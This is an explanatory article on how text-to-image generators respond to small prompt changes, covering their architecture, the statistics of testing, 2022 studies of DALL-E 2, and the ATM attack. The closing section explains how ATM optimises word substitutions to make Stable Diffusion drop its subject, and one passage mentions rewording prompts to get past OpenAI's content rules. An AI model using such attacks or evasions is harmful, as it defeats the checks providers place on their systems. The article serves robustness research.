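# How text-to-image generators fail when a prompt is slightly changed: Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney compared

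## How a prompt becomes a picture, and what counts as a failure

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Three such systems reached a wide public in 2022: DALL-E 2, from OpenAI; Midjourney, a commercial service from the company of the same name; and Stable Diffusion, whose trained weights anyone can download. All three draw many things well, but they can fail when someone adds, moves, replaces or misspells a word in a prompt that worked. The subject of the picture may go missing, merge with something else or turn into a different thing.

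*Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion drew the animal for "a photo of a bat", but drew a stick-like object and no animal for "a photo of a bat and a ball". Researchers call a small edit like this a prompt perturbation. The edit may have caused the animal to disappear, but the random noise from which the picture was generated may also be responsible. Or the generator may be poor at drawing scenes with two objects, however the prompt is worded. The picture may even have been wrongly scored as a failure, since "bat" can also mean a wooden stick. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the generator turns a prompt into a picture.

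### From words to pixels in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The list comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, gives the list's size as 49,408 entries. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) describes how the tokenizer ignores capital letters, puts a marker at each end of the text and uses a fixed length of 77 places. "A photo of a bat" takes up seven places, five for the words and two for the markers, and padding fills the other 70.

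Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the first versions of Stable Diffusion. Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, shows this step for the prompt "A picture of a puppy". The program looks up one vector for each token and another for its position, and adds the two. It then passes the sums through the text encoder, a network in which each vector picks up information from other places in the prompt. In CLIP's encoder, that information comes only from earlier tokens. The vector for "bat" is identical in "a photo of a bat" and "a photo of a bat and a ball" because the two prompts are the same up to that word, so the change from an animal to a stick came from the later vectors.

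CLIP learned to give a caption and its own picture vectors that point in similar directions, and to push the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. That comparison uses a single vector for the whole caption, taken from the end marker, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains. Stable Diffusion uses the vectors at all 77 positions, and CLIP's training shaped most of these vectors only indirectly.

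In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture and expand it again. This let them run the heavy computation on the compressed version. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels compresses to a grid of 64 by 64 places with four numbers in each, or 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. A new picture starts as noise, meaning random values that fill this grid. The seed, a number that the user can set, determines those values.

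A further network, the UNet, removes the noise in steps. There are 25 of them in the example that Hugging Face's *Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers* works through (Hugging Face is a company that hosts open models and maintains software for running them). At each step the UNet takes in the current grid, the step number and the text vectors, and predicts the noise in the grid; a scheduling rule then uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner grid. To train the network, Rombach and colleagues added known noise to compressed pictures and minimised the average of

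‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε is the added noise, z_t the noisy grid at step t, τ(y) the encoded caption, and ε_θ the network's prediction of the noise. The formula measures how well the network predicts noise, and it has no term for whether every object in the caption appears in the picture.

The prompt enters the UNet through cross-attention. For each place in the grid the network computes a query vector, Q, and for each text vector it computes a key, K, and a value, V. The result is

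softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The network compares one region's query with all 77 keys, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and gives the region a mixture of the values in those proportions. (Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range.) Since the weights add up to one, extra weight on "ball" leaves less for the other words in that region. Du and colleagues produced a heat map for the bat-and-ball picture and found the word "bat" strongly associated with the stick-like object, so the word still influenced the picture but produced the bat used to hit balls instead of the animal.

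Guidance then turns up the influence of the prompt. At each step the UNet makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program combines them:

guided prediction = empty + s × (prompt − empty)

With s = 1, this is the prediction with the prompt. Hugging Face's example sets s to 7.5, which makes the difference between the two predictions 7.5 times as large. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the method as a way to trade the diversity of the pictures against their quality. The network must also be able to work without text, so Stable Diffusion's developers dropped the caption 10 per cent of the time in the later part of training, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that released the model. Guidance amplifies whatever the text vectors contribute, including a wrong sense of "bat".

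After the last step the second half of the autoencoder expands the grid into a full-size picture.

### DALL-E 2, Midjourney and later open models

DALL-E 2 takes a different route from caption to picture, which Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe in detail. A network called the prior turns the caption y into a CLIP image vector z, in effect a guess at the vector that CLIP would assign to a fitting picture. A decoder then draws the picture x from z, with the caption as a second, optional input. In terms of probabilities:

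P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y)

The decoder produces an image of 64 by 64 pixels. Two more networks enlarge it to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels a side, and neither uses the caption.

This design affects tests of small wording changes in two ways. First, the process is random at two points, when the prior picks z and when the decoder starts from noise, so fixing the decoder's noise does not fix the whole process. Second, the scene's content has to pass largely through one vector of 1,024 numbers, whereas Stable Diffusion keeps a separate vector for each token. Ramesh and colleagues also fed the caption directly to the decoder, hoping this would supply aspects of language that CLIP misses, such as which property belongs to which object, but they found that it helped little.

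Midjourney offers its generator as a service, not a download, so testers can enter prompts and collect the pictures but cannot inspect text vectors or attention weights. Du and colleagues mention Midjourney and DALL-E 2 as products that use Stable Diffusion, but OpenAI's paper contradicts this for DALL-E 2, so the remark is weak evidence about Midjourney. Attributing a Midjourney failure to CLIP or cross-attention therefore requires separate evidence, even when its pictures go wrong in the same way as other generators' pictures. Some commercial services also use a language model to rewrite the prompt first, so the generator never receives the user's own words.

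Later open models changed the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses OpenCLIP ViT-H, an open counterpart of OpenAI's CLIP, while DeepFloyd, another open generator, uses T5-XXL, a large model trained only on text. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) compared the two by feeding the output of each encoder's intermediate layers to the picture-forming network and noting which object appeared first. They used prompts with two nouns, one of which depended grammatically on the other. In Stable Diffusion, the noun that came first in the sentence tended to appear at an earlier layer, whatever its grammatical role. It did so in 58.4 per cent of cases when it was the governing noun and 54.9 per cent when it was the dependent one. In DeepFloyd, the governing noun appeared earlier in about 51 per cent of cases, wherever it stood in the sentence. The samples were small, with 40 prompts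 in each group, and the two systems differ in much besides the encoder. Still, the result is a reason to expect that reordering a prompt will affect some generators more than others. According to Hugging Face's *Quickstart*, some current models have more than one text encoder, and some replace the UNet with a network called a diffusion transformer.

### Three kinds of change to a prompt

Studies use the term "prompt perturbation" for very different kinds of edits. How the generator should respond depends on the kind of edit.

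| Kind of change | Example | Correct response | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving change | "a photo of a bat" becomes "a photograph of a bat" | Any picture that suited the old prompt also suits the new one | The subject disappears or changes |
| Minimal meaning change | "few books" becomes "many books" | A picture that differs in the respect that the edit names | The picture stays as it was |
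| Added content | "a photo of a bat" becomes "a photo of a bat and a ball" | The old subject and the new one both appear | One is missing, or the two merge |

A generator that ignored the edited word altogether would do perfectly on the first row and fail on the second, so a single "robustness" score is hard to interpret without knowing which edits went into it.

A small edit to a prompt may or may not change its meaning. One wrong letter may leave a word recognisable, so that the old picture remains correct, or it may turn "bat" into "cat", which needs a different picture. Generators can respond well to a small change in meaning. Ramesh and colleagues took a picture of an adult lion, computed the difference between the CLIP text vectors for "a photo of an adult lion" and "a photo of lion cub", moved the picture's own vector part of the way in that direction, and decoded the result into a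 picture of a cub. The example is one of a few chosen for display, so it shows that CLIP can register such an edit but not how often it does.

The bat example in the third row is hard to classify. "A photo of a bat" can mean the animal or the sports equipment, and adding "and a ball" makes the sporting meaning more likely in ordinary English too. The second picture is a failure for a user who wanted the animal, but it is arguably what a user asked for if they typed the longer prompt with nothing else in mind. Du and colleagues count such cases as successes for their attack because they start from the animal as the desired subject. That convention is reasonable, but it means the failure rate partly measures the ambiguity of English.

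### Omission, fusion and binding errors

Subject omission means that a requested object is missing from the picture; some papers call it catastrophic neglect. In one example, Du and colleagues replaced the word "peak" with "peafowl" in a prompt that asked for a mountain, and the resulting picture showed the bird but no mountain. They then encoded a short prompt for each subject separately and joined the results, so that the rest of the sentence could not interfere. The mountain was still almost entirely missing, which suggests that the omission came from pairing the two subjects rather than from the phrasing around them.

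In subject fusion, two requested objects merge into one. For "a photo of a silver salmon and a feather", Stable Diffusion drew a feather with the outline of a salmon. Fusion is easy to confuse with omission when counting failures, because one judge may accept the shape as a fish and another may record the salmon as missing.

A binding error gives a property such as colour or shape to the wrong object. The classic test is the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Ramesh and colleagues reported that their design handled it worse than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator that does not use a CLIP image vector. Their explanation is that the CLIP vector does not explicitly tie properties to objects. When they encoded finished pictures with CLIP and had the decoder redraw them, they often found that the colours of two objects had changed places. The decoder had no prompt in that test, so wording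 cannot have caused the swaps. Stable Diffusion's developers at CompVis report the same problem, giving "A red cube on top of a blue sphere" as an example of what the model does badly. If swapping the colours in such a prompt produces a wrong picture, the most likely explanation is that the generator was weak on both versions.

### Why one picture per prompt proves little

A single prompt can produce a vast number of pictures, and the seed determines which one appears. The software uses a new seed for each run unless the user fixes it, as Hugging Face's *Reproducibility* explains. Even a fixed seed does not guarantee an identical picture across machines and software versions.

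Suppose a generator draws the bat correctly on 80 per cent of seeds, and a harmless rewording doesn't change that rate. A tester who makes one picture for each prompt will still see the original succeed and the rewording fail in 16 per cent of trials (0.8 × 0.2). If the tester tries 20 such rewordings with one picture each, the chance that at least one fails is about 99 per cent. A striking pair of pictures may come from such a search, and running the same two prompts again on fresh seeds tests whether the rewording caused the failure.

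More seeds help, but it takes many to distinguish a real drop from chance. Suppose a prompt succeeds on 8 of 10 seeds and its variant on 5 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least as unlikely as this one if the wording made no difference. If the 13 successes were distributed at random among the 20 pictures, the original prompt would get eight or more of them about 17.5 per cent of the time. An equally large gap in the other direction is just as probable, so p is about 0.35, which means chance alone would produce such a result in roughly one comparison out of three. With 80 successes out of 100 against 50 out of 100, the percentages are the same, but p falls below 0.0001.

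Confidence intervals support the same conclusion. Wilson's method, a standard way to compute them for proportions, puts the true success rate between 49 and 94 per cent for a result of 8 out of 10, and between 24 and 76 per cent for 5 out of 10. With 100 seeds at the same observed rates, the intervals shrink to 71 to 87 per cent and 40 to 60 per cent, and no longer overlap.

Testers can learn somewhat more from the same number of pictures if they use the same seeds for both prompts and compare the results seed by seed. This calls for a paired test, because Fisher's test assumes independent samples. The small experiment would still be inconclusive. Even if the variant failed on three seeds where the original succeeded, and the reverse never happened, the exact paired test would give p = 0.25.

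Many studies use a large number of prompts but only a few seeds per prompt. Toker and colleagues, for instance, used four. With four seeds, the difference between two prompts reaches the customary 0.05 threshold in Fisher's test only if one prompt succeeds every time and the other fails every time. Such a study can show that a kind of edit does harm on average, which is often the more useful finding, but it provides little evidence about any one pair in its figures. It should also report the failure rate of the unedited prompts, which is the share of pictures that do not match their prompts over a stated set of prompts and seeds. If the original prompts fail half the time, a 50 per cent failure rate after the edit is no evidence that the edit does harm.

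### Deciding whether a picture matches

All these counts depend on a judge, the person or model that decides whether a picture matches its prompt. Using CLIP itself as the judge takes no human labour. A program encodes the prompt and the picture as vectors and computes their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To count failures, someone must choose a threshold for this score, and CLIP can misjudge pictures. Ramesh and colleagues show a known trick in which an apple carries a written label, "iPod". Given a choice between apple, iPod and pizza, CLIP gave iPod a probability of 99.98 per cent. The method is also partly circular when the generator contains CLIP. DALL-E 2's prior generates two image vectors and keeps the one with the higher dot product with the prompt's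 vector, so a CLIP score partly measures what the system has already selected for.

Another option is to put questions to a vision-language model, which takes in a picture and text and answers in text. Specific questions, such as whether there is a bat, whether there is a ball and whether the ball is red, can tell an omission from a binding error, which a single similarity score cannot. Toker and colleagues collected answers to roughly 66,560 questions about their pictures, 37 per cent of them from OpenAI's GPT-4V and the rest from ten human annotators, and found high agreement between the model and the humans. That agreement may not extend to harder questions, on which automatic judges make errors.

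Researchers usually check the other two against human labels, which also depend on what the annotators have to decide. In the evaluation of DALL-E 2, people chose which of two pictures better matched a caption, or answered "Not sure". They preferred OpenAI's new design to GLIDE 45.3 per cent of the time. This comparison ranks the two systems but does not give a failure rate, because both pictures in a pair may be wrong or both right. A yes-or-no question about each picture does give one, provided the annotators know which meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "bat", is intended.

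## DALL-E 2 in 2022: relations, word meanings and syntax tested by hand

Researchers began testing DALL-E 2 within weeks of its release in spring 2022. They wrote prompts by hand, choosing sentences that they expected to cause trouble, and looked at what came back. The first results came from Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*. In August Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, reported a larger experiment on relations such as "on" and "under". Two more studies followed in October: Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, examined words with two meanings, and Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) examined grammar. (Another early paper, *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022), concerned nonsense words that seemed to have a private meaning for the system.)

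| Study | Prompts | Pictures per prompt | Judges | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and colleagues | 14 | 10 | The authors | At least one correct picture for 5 prompts; all ten correct for none |
| Conwell and Ullman | 75 | 18 | 169 people recruited online | 22.2 per cent average agreement that picture and prompt matched |
| Rassin and colleagues | 17 with an ambiguous word, plus pairs of prompts for leaking properties | 12 | No outside raters described | Both senses drawn in about 80 per cent of pictures |
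| Leivada and colleagues | 40 sets of one or two prompts | 4 | The authors | About 30 per cent correct |

Most of these prompts were not paired with a slightly changed version. A low score on an unpaired prompt is evidence that DALL-E 2 was weak at that kind of scene, but it doesn't show whether different wording would have helped. The pairs are therefore more useful than the headline percentages for understanding the effect of small prompt changes.

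### Long prompts and unwanted umbrellas

Marcus and colleagues designed their 14 captions to probe suspected weaknesses. They ran three candidates through Google's image search to see how easily they could find matching pictures, then rejected two and modified another. Many captions combined several requirements. In one, a donkey and an octopus hold the two ends of a rope while a cat jumps over it. All ten pictures contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and some many-legged creature, but none showed more than one of the relations correctly.

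From such results they concluded that DALL-E 2 almost always drew every object when a caption named two or three, but was more likely to omit some when it named more. When a caption asked for a tomato on a pumpkin on a kitchen stool, with a fork stuck in the pumpkin, only two of the ten pictures showed both the tomato and the pumpkin.

The researchers accidentally tested repeated runs with one caption, which described a couple in evening dress caught in heavy rain with no umbrellas. Two of the first ten pictures had an umbrella. OpenAI did not allow testers to publish photographic pictures of people who might be recognisable, so the researchers began the caption with "An oil painting of", and five of the next ten pictures had umbrellas. On a third run, eight did, with a caption that the researchers failed to record but thought was probably identical.

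The added words may not explain the first rise, because the second rise is just as large and came with little or no change of wording. Fisher's test gives p of about 0.35 for each step, so chance could explain both. Only the gap between the first and third runs looks unusual (p is about 0.02), and that p-value overstates the evidence because the gap was picked as the widest of three.

Whether 5 out of 14 is a good score depends on the use. As Marcus and colleagues point out, an illustrator can pick the best of ten pictures, but a safety-critical application must meet a much higher standard. They also mention a blogger, Swimmer963, who tried many versions of each request and in several cases never got the intended picture. That suggests a general weakness in those cases, since rewording the request should have helped if the phrasing were the only problem.

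### The same meaning in different grammar

Leivada and colleagues tested eight grammatical constructions in August and October 2022. They wrote five sets of prompts for each construction and scored every picture as right or wrong. The averages below for each construction are calculated from the scores in their appendix.

| Construction | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | "The plate was broken by the woman" | 5% |
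| Coordination | "The man is drinking water and the woman is drinking orange juice" | 20% |
| Negation | "A tall woman without a handbag" | 25% |
| Ellipsis (words left out) | "The man drinks water and the woman orange juice" | 25% |
| Word order | "The dog is chasing the man" | about 33% |
| Pronouns | "The man takes a picture of himself" | 40% |
| Comparatives | "The plate has more peas than carrots" | 45% |
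| Structural ambiguity | "The man saw the boy in his car" | 50% |

There is only weak evidence that changing a prompt from active to passive ruins the picture, although this looks like the clearest case of a harmless rewording that does. Only one of the five passive sets includes an active version, "the woman broke the vase". Leivada and colleagues describe its pictures as somewhat accurate in the main text, but in the appendix they score the whole set at zero because the pictures for the active sentence showed neither the breaking nor its aftermath. By that scoring, the active version failed too. The other four sets failed mostly because the pictures showed a broken object and no person. This counts as omitting the subject if the picture has to show who broke the object, but a viewer could reasonably accept a shattered plate as a picture of a plate that a woman broke.

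The comparative prompts include a better test, which the researchers do not discuss. "The bowl has more cucumbers than strawberries" scored zero, and so did "the bowl has fewer strawberries than cucumbers", which means the same thing. "More peas than carrots" scored 75 per cent, and so did "fewer carrots than peas". The scores changed with the foods but not with the wording. With four pictures per prompt this is only a hint, but it suggests that the failures had more to do with what DALL-E 2 had learned about bowls of strawberries than with grammar.

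Another pair of prompts with the same meaning was "The man gave the letter to the woman" and "The man gave the woman the letter". According to the main text, the version with "to" did better. In the appendix, two of the four pictures in the first row and three of the four in the second were accepted, which would favour the other version if the rows follow the order of the prompts. A difference of one picture is too small to show that either version did better.

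Leivada and colleagues contrast DALL-E 2 with young children, who master these constructions early, but the ages they cite come from separate studies that used different tasks. *A comparative investigation of compositional syntax and semantics in DALL·E* (2025) later partly addressed this by testing DALL-E 2 and its successor on sentences from comprehension tests for young children. Leivada and colleagues also concede that their pass-or-fail scoring is crude, and say they wanted to identify types of error and leave the size of each for later work.

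### Who is on what, and who does what to whom

Conwell and Ullman thought the earlier tests had used too few prompts, prompts that were too long, or the researchers' own judgement of the pictures. They kept their prompts short, in the manner of "a box on a knife", and covered 15 relations:

- eight physical relations: in, on, under, covering, near, occluded by, hanging over and tied to;
- seven "agentic" relations, in which a person, robot or animal acts: pushing, pulling, touching, hitting, kicking, helping and hindering.

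For each relation, they drew five pairs at random from a list of six objects and six agents, with a few restrictions (only a blanket could cover something, for instance). This kept them from hand-picking the pairs that would look worst. They took the first 18 pictures for each of the 75 prompts, 1,350 in all. Participants saw the 18 pictures in a grid under the prompt and clicked on those that matched it. On average, about 23 participants rated each picture.

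Agreement, the average share of raters who accepted a picture, was 22.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 18.3 to 26.6). It was 16.9 per cent for physical relations and 28.4 per cent for agentic ones. These figures only approximate a success rate, because a picture accepted by a quarter of raters adds to the average even though a majority vote would reject it. No relation had agreement significantly above 50 per cent.

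The higher score for agentic relations may partly reflect generous judges. Conwell and Ullman suspected that when a prompt is about helping, people who see one robot touching another persuade themselves that it is helping. In a later paper, *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) dropped these relations, explaining that most people will accept a picture of a robot and a human holding hands as either "helping" or "hindering".

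Agreement varied widely within a single relation, with 87 per cent for "child touching a bowl" and 11 per cent for "a monkey touching an iguana". Conwell and Ullman infer that DALL-E 2 succeeded where its training pictures already contained the scene. They illustrate this with "a spoon in a cup", which it drew easily, and "a cup on a spoon", which it did not. The pair is a poor test of this idea because the edit changes the preposition as well as the order of the objects, and the second scene is physically awkward. It was also not part of the main experiment, which did not include spoons.

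Leivada and colleagues tested cleaner swaps. All four pictures for "the man is watering the plant" were correct, but none were for "the plant is watering the man". Three of four were correct for a mother combing a boy, and none for the boy combing the mother. The difference is statistically significant for the watering pair (Fisher's test, p is about 0.03) but not for the combing pair. Both pairs use nearly the same words in each prompt, and DALL-E 2 did worse on the less familiar scene, as Conwell and Ullman's explanation would predict.

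### One word drawn twice

A reader can take the bat in "a flying bat" to be an animal or a wooden stick, but not both at once. Rassin and colleagues looked for prompts on which DALL-E 2 broke this rule of human language.

DALL-E 2 had a default sense for most ambiguous words. It tended to draw "fan" as the cooling device, for example. Of the 17 words tested, only "bass" and "date" produced both senses without context. For most of the others, the researchers added context that suggested the less usual sense but also fit the default. In "a fan at a hot sports event", the event suggests a supporter and the heat suits a cooling fan, and all 12 pictures showed both. For "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", 11 of 12 pictures showed both the animal and a baseball bat.

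Across the 17 prompts, 80.3 per cent of pictures showed the doubling. Rassin and colleagues report a total of 216 pictures, but 17 prompts with 12 pictures each make 204. The counts in their appendix add up to 164 of those 204, which fits the percentage.

They also found properties leaking from one noun to another. For "a fish and a gold ingot", DALL-E 2 drew a gold ingot and a golden fish. Both objects were golden, unlike in an ordinary binding error. To check that the fish would not have been golden anyway, they wrote a control prompt for each case, with a small edit meant to prevent the leak.

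| Original prompt | What leaked | Edited prompt | Pictures with the effect, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A fish and a gold ingot" | Golden fish | "A fish and an ingot" | 12 of 12, then 0 |
| "Food and a cone hat" | Ice-cream cones | "Food and a birthday hat" | 12 of 12, then 0 |
| "A seal is opening a letter" | A sealed letter | "A large water mammal is opening a letter" | 10 of 12, then 1 |
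| "A zebra and a street" | A pedestrian crossing | "A zebra and a gravel street" | 10 of 12, then 0 |
| "A ladybug and a person" | The person is a woman | "A bug and a person" | 11 of 12, then 6 |

In six prompt pairs where a modifier spread to a second noun, the effect appeared in 97.2 per cent of pictures for the original prompts and 15.2 per cent for the controls. In ten pairs where one object altered another, the figures were 92.5 and 6.6 per cent. Random starting noise does not explain differences this large, since even the drop from 10 of 12 to none has p below 0.0001.

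Some of the edits do not isolate the cause, however. Replacing the seal with "a large water mammal" does, because it changes the suspected source of the leak and keeps the letter. The zebra example keeps the zebra and changes the street to a gravel street. Gravel streets rarely have pedestrian crossings, with or without a zebra nearby, so DALL-E 2 may just draw crossings on ordinary streets. "A horse and a street" would have tested that. Four of the ten pairs have this flaw. The remedy for doubling has a similar problem. The prompt "a fruit bat is flying over a stadium" produced only the animal, but it also drops the word "baseball", and the researchers report no count for that prompt.

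Removing the ambiguous word did not always stop DALL-E 2 from drawing both of its meanings. The prompt "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" describes a crane without naming it, and DALL-E 2 drew a construction crane along with the bird. It did not draw a construction crane for "a bird and a construction site". Rassin and colleagues took this as a sign that the system first converts the description into a concept and then draws from the concept.

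A month later *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) offered an explanation, with experiments on Stable Diffusion. It argues that CLIP encodes an ambiguous word as the sum of the vectors for its meanings. A translation program must choose one meaning to pick an output word, but a diffusion model doesn't have to choose, so both meanings can appear in the picture. When Stable Diffusion was given the sum of the encodings of two different words, it could produce both objects, and arithmetic on an ambiguous word's vector could favour one meaning. This makes the mechanism plausible for DALL-E 2, which also relies on CLIP, but nobody outside OpenAI could run the same experiment on its vectors.

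In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) gave 171 ambiguous words, each on its own, to 11 open models with 50 seeds per word. Human raters found doubling in about 5 per cent of the pictures. This is consistent with the 80 per cent for DALL-E 2, where doubling depended mostly on context and most words on their own kept to one sense. The 80 per cent comes from prompts built to trigger doubling, so it is a poor guide to how common the fault is in ordinary use.

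The rate of doubling also depends on whether people or a model judge the pictures. Kaskov and colleagues had a language model expand the single words into fuller prompts for one generator. Doubling fell from 5.54 to 5.03 per cent according to people, and from 9.58 to 5.66 per cent according to a vision-language model. With 8,550 pictures each with and without expansion, the drop that people saw is small enough to be chance (p is about 0.14 on a simple test), while the model's ratings would have supported a claim of a large improvement.

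Rassin and colleagues had only informal impressions of other 2022 generators. DALL-E mini, a much smaller open model, drew only the common meaning of each word. Stable Diffusion doubled less often, partly because it often failed to follow the prompt at all. They suspected that weaker models looked better on this test because those models captured less of the sentence.

### Trying the prompts on DALL-E 3

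The four studies may not have tested quite the same system, because DALL-E 2 changed while people were testing it. It became available as a public beta in July 2022, between the first study and the others. *A Friendly Face* (2023) records that OpenAI altered it to draw a wider range of people for prompts such as "a portrait of a teacher". OpenAI has since withdrawn DALL-E 2, so the closest available way to check the results is to give the same prompts to its successor, DALL-E 3.

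Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, tested DALL-E 3 with Conwell and Ullman's 75 prompts, 25 of them slightly reworded, mainly to get past OpenAI's content rules. DALL-E 3 normally has a language model revise the prompt first, so they told it not to and repeated each request until the final prompt matched theirs exactly. Agreement was higher than for DALL-E 2 on every relation tested. For "in", "on" and "near", it rose from below 40 per cent to above 80 per cent.

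They then swapped subject and object in 30 of the prompts, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Agreement fell significantly (p = 0.001), most sharply for "on", "in" and "chasing". It barely changed for "near" and "touching", where the swap doesn't alter the meaning. This is much better evidence about wording than anything from 2022, because it compares each prompt with a version that uses the same words. Fu and colleagues attribute the fall to the rarity of the reversed scenes. The direct support for that is weak, because the likelihood that a language model assigned to a prompt had a correlation of only 0.09 with agreement.

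In their own follow-up, Conwell and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 on 35 new prompts covering seven physical relations. Agreement averaged 45 per cent, against 16.9 per cent for DALL-E 2 on similar prompts. They also found a stronger link between agreement and how often parts of the phrase occur in books, with a correlation of 0.43. Marcus and Davis later cited this follow-up as evidence that any single picture may be right but users have little guarantee of it.

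Negation remained the harder problem. When Conwell and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 for "something that is not" a named object and kept the prompt as written, raters accepted 12.3 per cent of the pictures on average. Letting the language model revise the prompt raised that to 40.7 per cent. They believe the revision worked best when it replaced the unwanted object's name with something else, but this happened in only about 13 per cent of cases.

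## Stable Diffusion is Unstable: an attack that makes the subject vanish

In all the DALL-E 2 tests, a person had to think of prompts that might fail. Du and colleagues objected that this method finds only a few failures and relies on human judgement to score the results. They built Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models (ATM), a program that searches for failures automatically. Given "a photo of a warthog", ATM adds or replaces words around "warthog" until a classifier no longer labels the picture as a warthog.

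The search needs the generator's weights because it calculates how a change of wording would affect the picture. Du and colleagues therefore ran it only on Stable Diffusion, then tried some of the finished prompts on Midjourney and DALL-E 2.

### How ATM chooses words

Programs usually tune numbers by gradient descent, which means changing each number slightly in the direction that improves the result. This doesn't work directly on words, since nothing lies a small step away from "ball". ATM instead keeps a table of scores, ω, with a row for each place in the prompt that it may change and a column for each word in its vocabulary. To fill place k, it adds a random number g to each score and converts the totals into weights that add up to one:

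weight of word i = exp((ω_k,i + g_k,i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((ω_k,j + g_k,j) / τ)

This formula is the Gumbel-Softmax, named after the Gumbel distribution that supplies the random numbers. The temperature τ controls how strongly the top word dominates. Suppose three candidate words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Without the random numbers, τ = 1 gives them weights of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, while τ = 0.1 gives the first word more than 99.99 per cent.

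ATM multiplies each word's vector by its weight and adds up the results. At a low temperature the sum is almost one word's vector, but it still changes smoothly when the scores change, so gradient descent can work on it. The random numbers make repeated draws from the same table differ, so one finished table can supply many attack prompts. In the example, the first word would be chosen in about 67 per cent of draws.

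A mask, M, protects the subject. It is 0 at the position of the subject noun and 1 everywhere else, and the program computes

new prompt = (1 − M) · original + M · sampled words

so that "warthog" always stays. Stable Diffusion then draws a picture, and a classifier built from CLIP gives it a score h_i for each possible class. If y is the correct class, the margin loss is

max(0, h_y − max_{i≠y} h_i + κ)

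The loss shrinks as the correct class falls behind its best-scoring rival, and reaches zero when the rival leads by κ. Du and colleagues set κ to 30, so the search keeps pushing after the label has flipped. (Their written objective asks for the largest loss, but their algorithm goes downhill, which is the direction that makes sense for this formula.)

With this loss alone, the search could settle on any string of words, so ATM has two further constraints. One is for fluency. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, and ATM compares those predictions, q, with its own word weights, p:

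fluency loss = −Σ_i Σ_j p_i(j) · log q(j | words before place i)

The loss is high when ATM favours words that the language model finds unlikely. The other constraint keeps the new prompt close in meaning to the old one. It uses BERTScore, which matches each word of the old prompt with the most similar word of the new one:

S = Σ_i w_i · max_j (v_i · v′_j)

Here v_i and v′_j are the language model's vectors for words in the old and new prompts, and the weight w_i is larger for rarer words. ATM penalizes both the fluency loss and 1 − S, and two settings, λ and γ, control how much each counts relative to the margin loss.

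The program runs in two stages. In the search stage, it samples a prompt, generates and classifies a picture, and adjusts the table, repeating these steps 100 times for each original prompt. In the second stage, it samples 100 attack prompts from the fixed table, generates one picture for each, and saves every prompt whose picture the classifier gets wrong.

### Success rates on 1,000 subjects

The subjects came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers use to test classifiers. For each class, the short prompt was "A photo of" followed by the class name. ChatGPT generated the long prompts within CLIP's 77-token limit, and people checked that each contained the subject noun. For comparison, Du and colleagues also changed prompts at random.

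| Prompts | Changes | Success rate of attack | Similarity to original prompt | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None | not given | 1.00 | 18.51 |
| Short | Random | 79.2% | 0.69 | 29.21 |
| Short | ATM | 91.1% | 0.72 | 30.09 |
| Long | None | not given | 1.00 | 17.95 |
| Long | Random | 41.4% | 0.94 | 24.16 |
| Long | ATM | 81.2% | 0.84 | 29.65 |

Similarity here is the cosine similarity between CLIP's text vectors for the two prompts. FID, or Fréchet inception distance, measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a set of real photographs, so a lower score is better.

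On short prompts, random changes worked nearly as well as ATM. Du and colleagues say this is because prompts with few tokens are fragile. Almost any edit to a prompt this short also changes the image it describes.

ATM's lead is much larger on long prompts, but the comparison is uneven because the random edits changed the prompts less (a similarity of 0.94 to the originals, against 0.84 for ATM). When Du and colleagues stopped the search after 50 rounds instead of 100, the attack prompts were closer to the originals than the random ones, with a similarity of 0.97, and the success rate was still 68.7 per cent. The choice of words therefore matters as well as the amount of change. With 150 rounds, success fell to 67.2 per cent and FID rose to 45.23, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

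They also removed the constraints in turn, using the long prompts:

| Constraints | Success rate | Similarity to original prompt | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.3% | 0.37 | 39.14 |
| Similarity only | 89.8% | 0.51 | 39.93 |
| Fluency only | 81.7% | 0.79 | 29.37 |
| Both | 81.2% | 0.84 | 29.65 |

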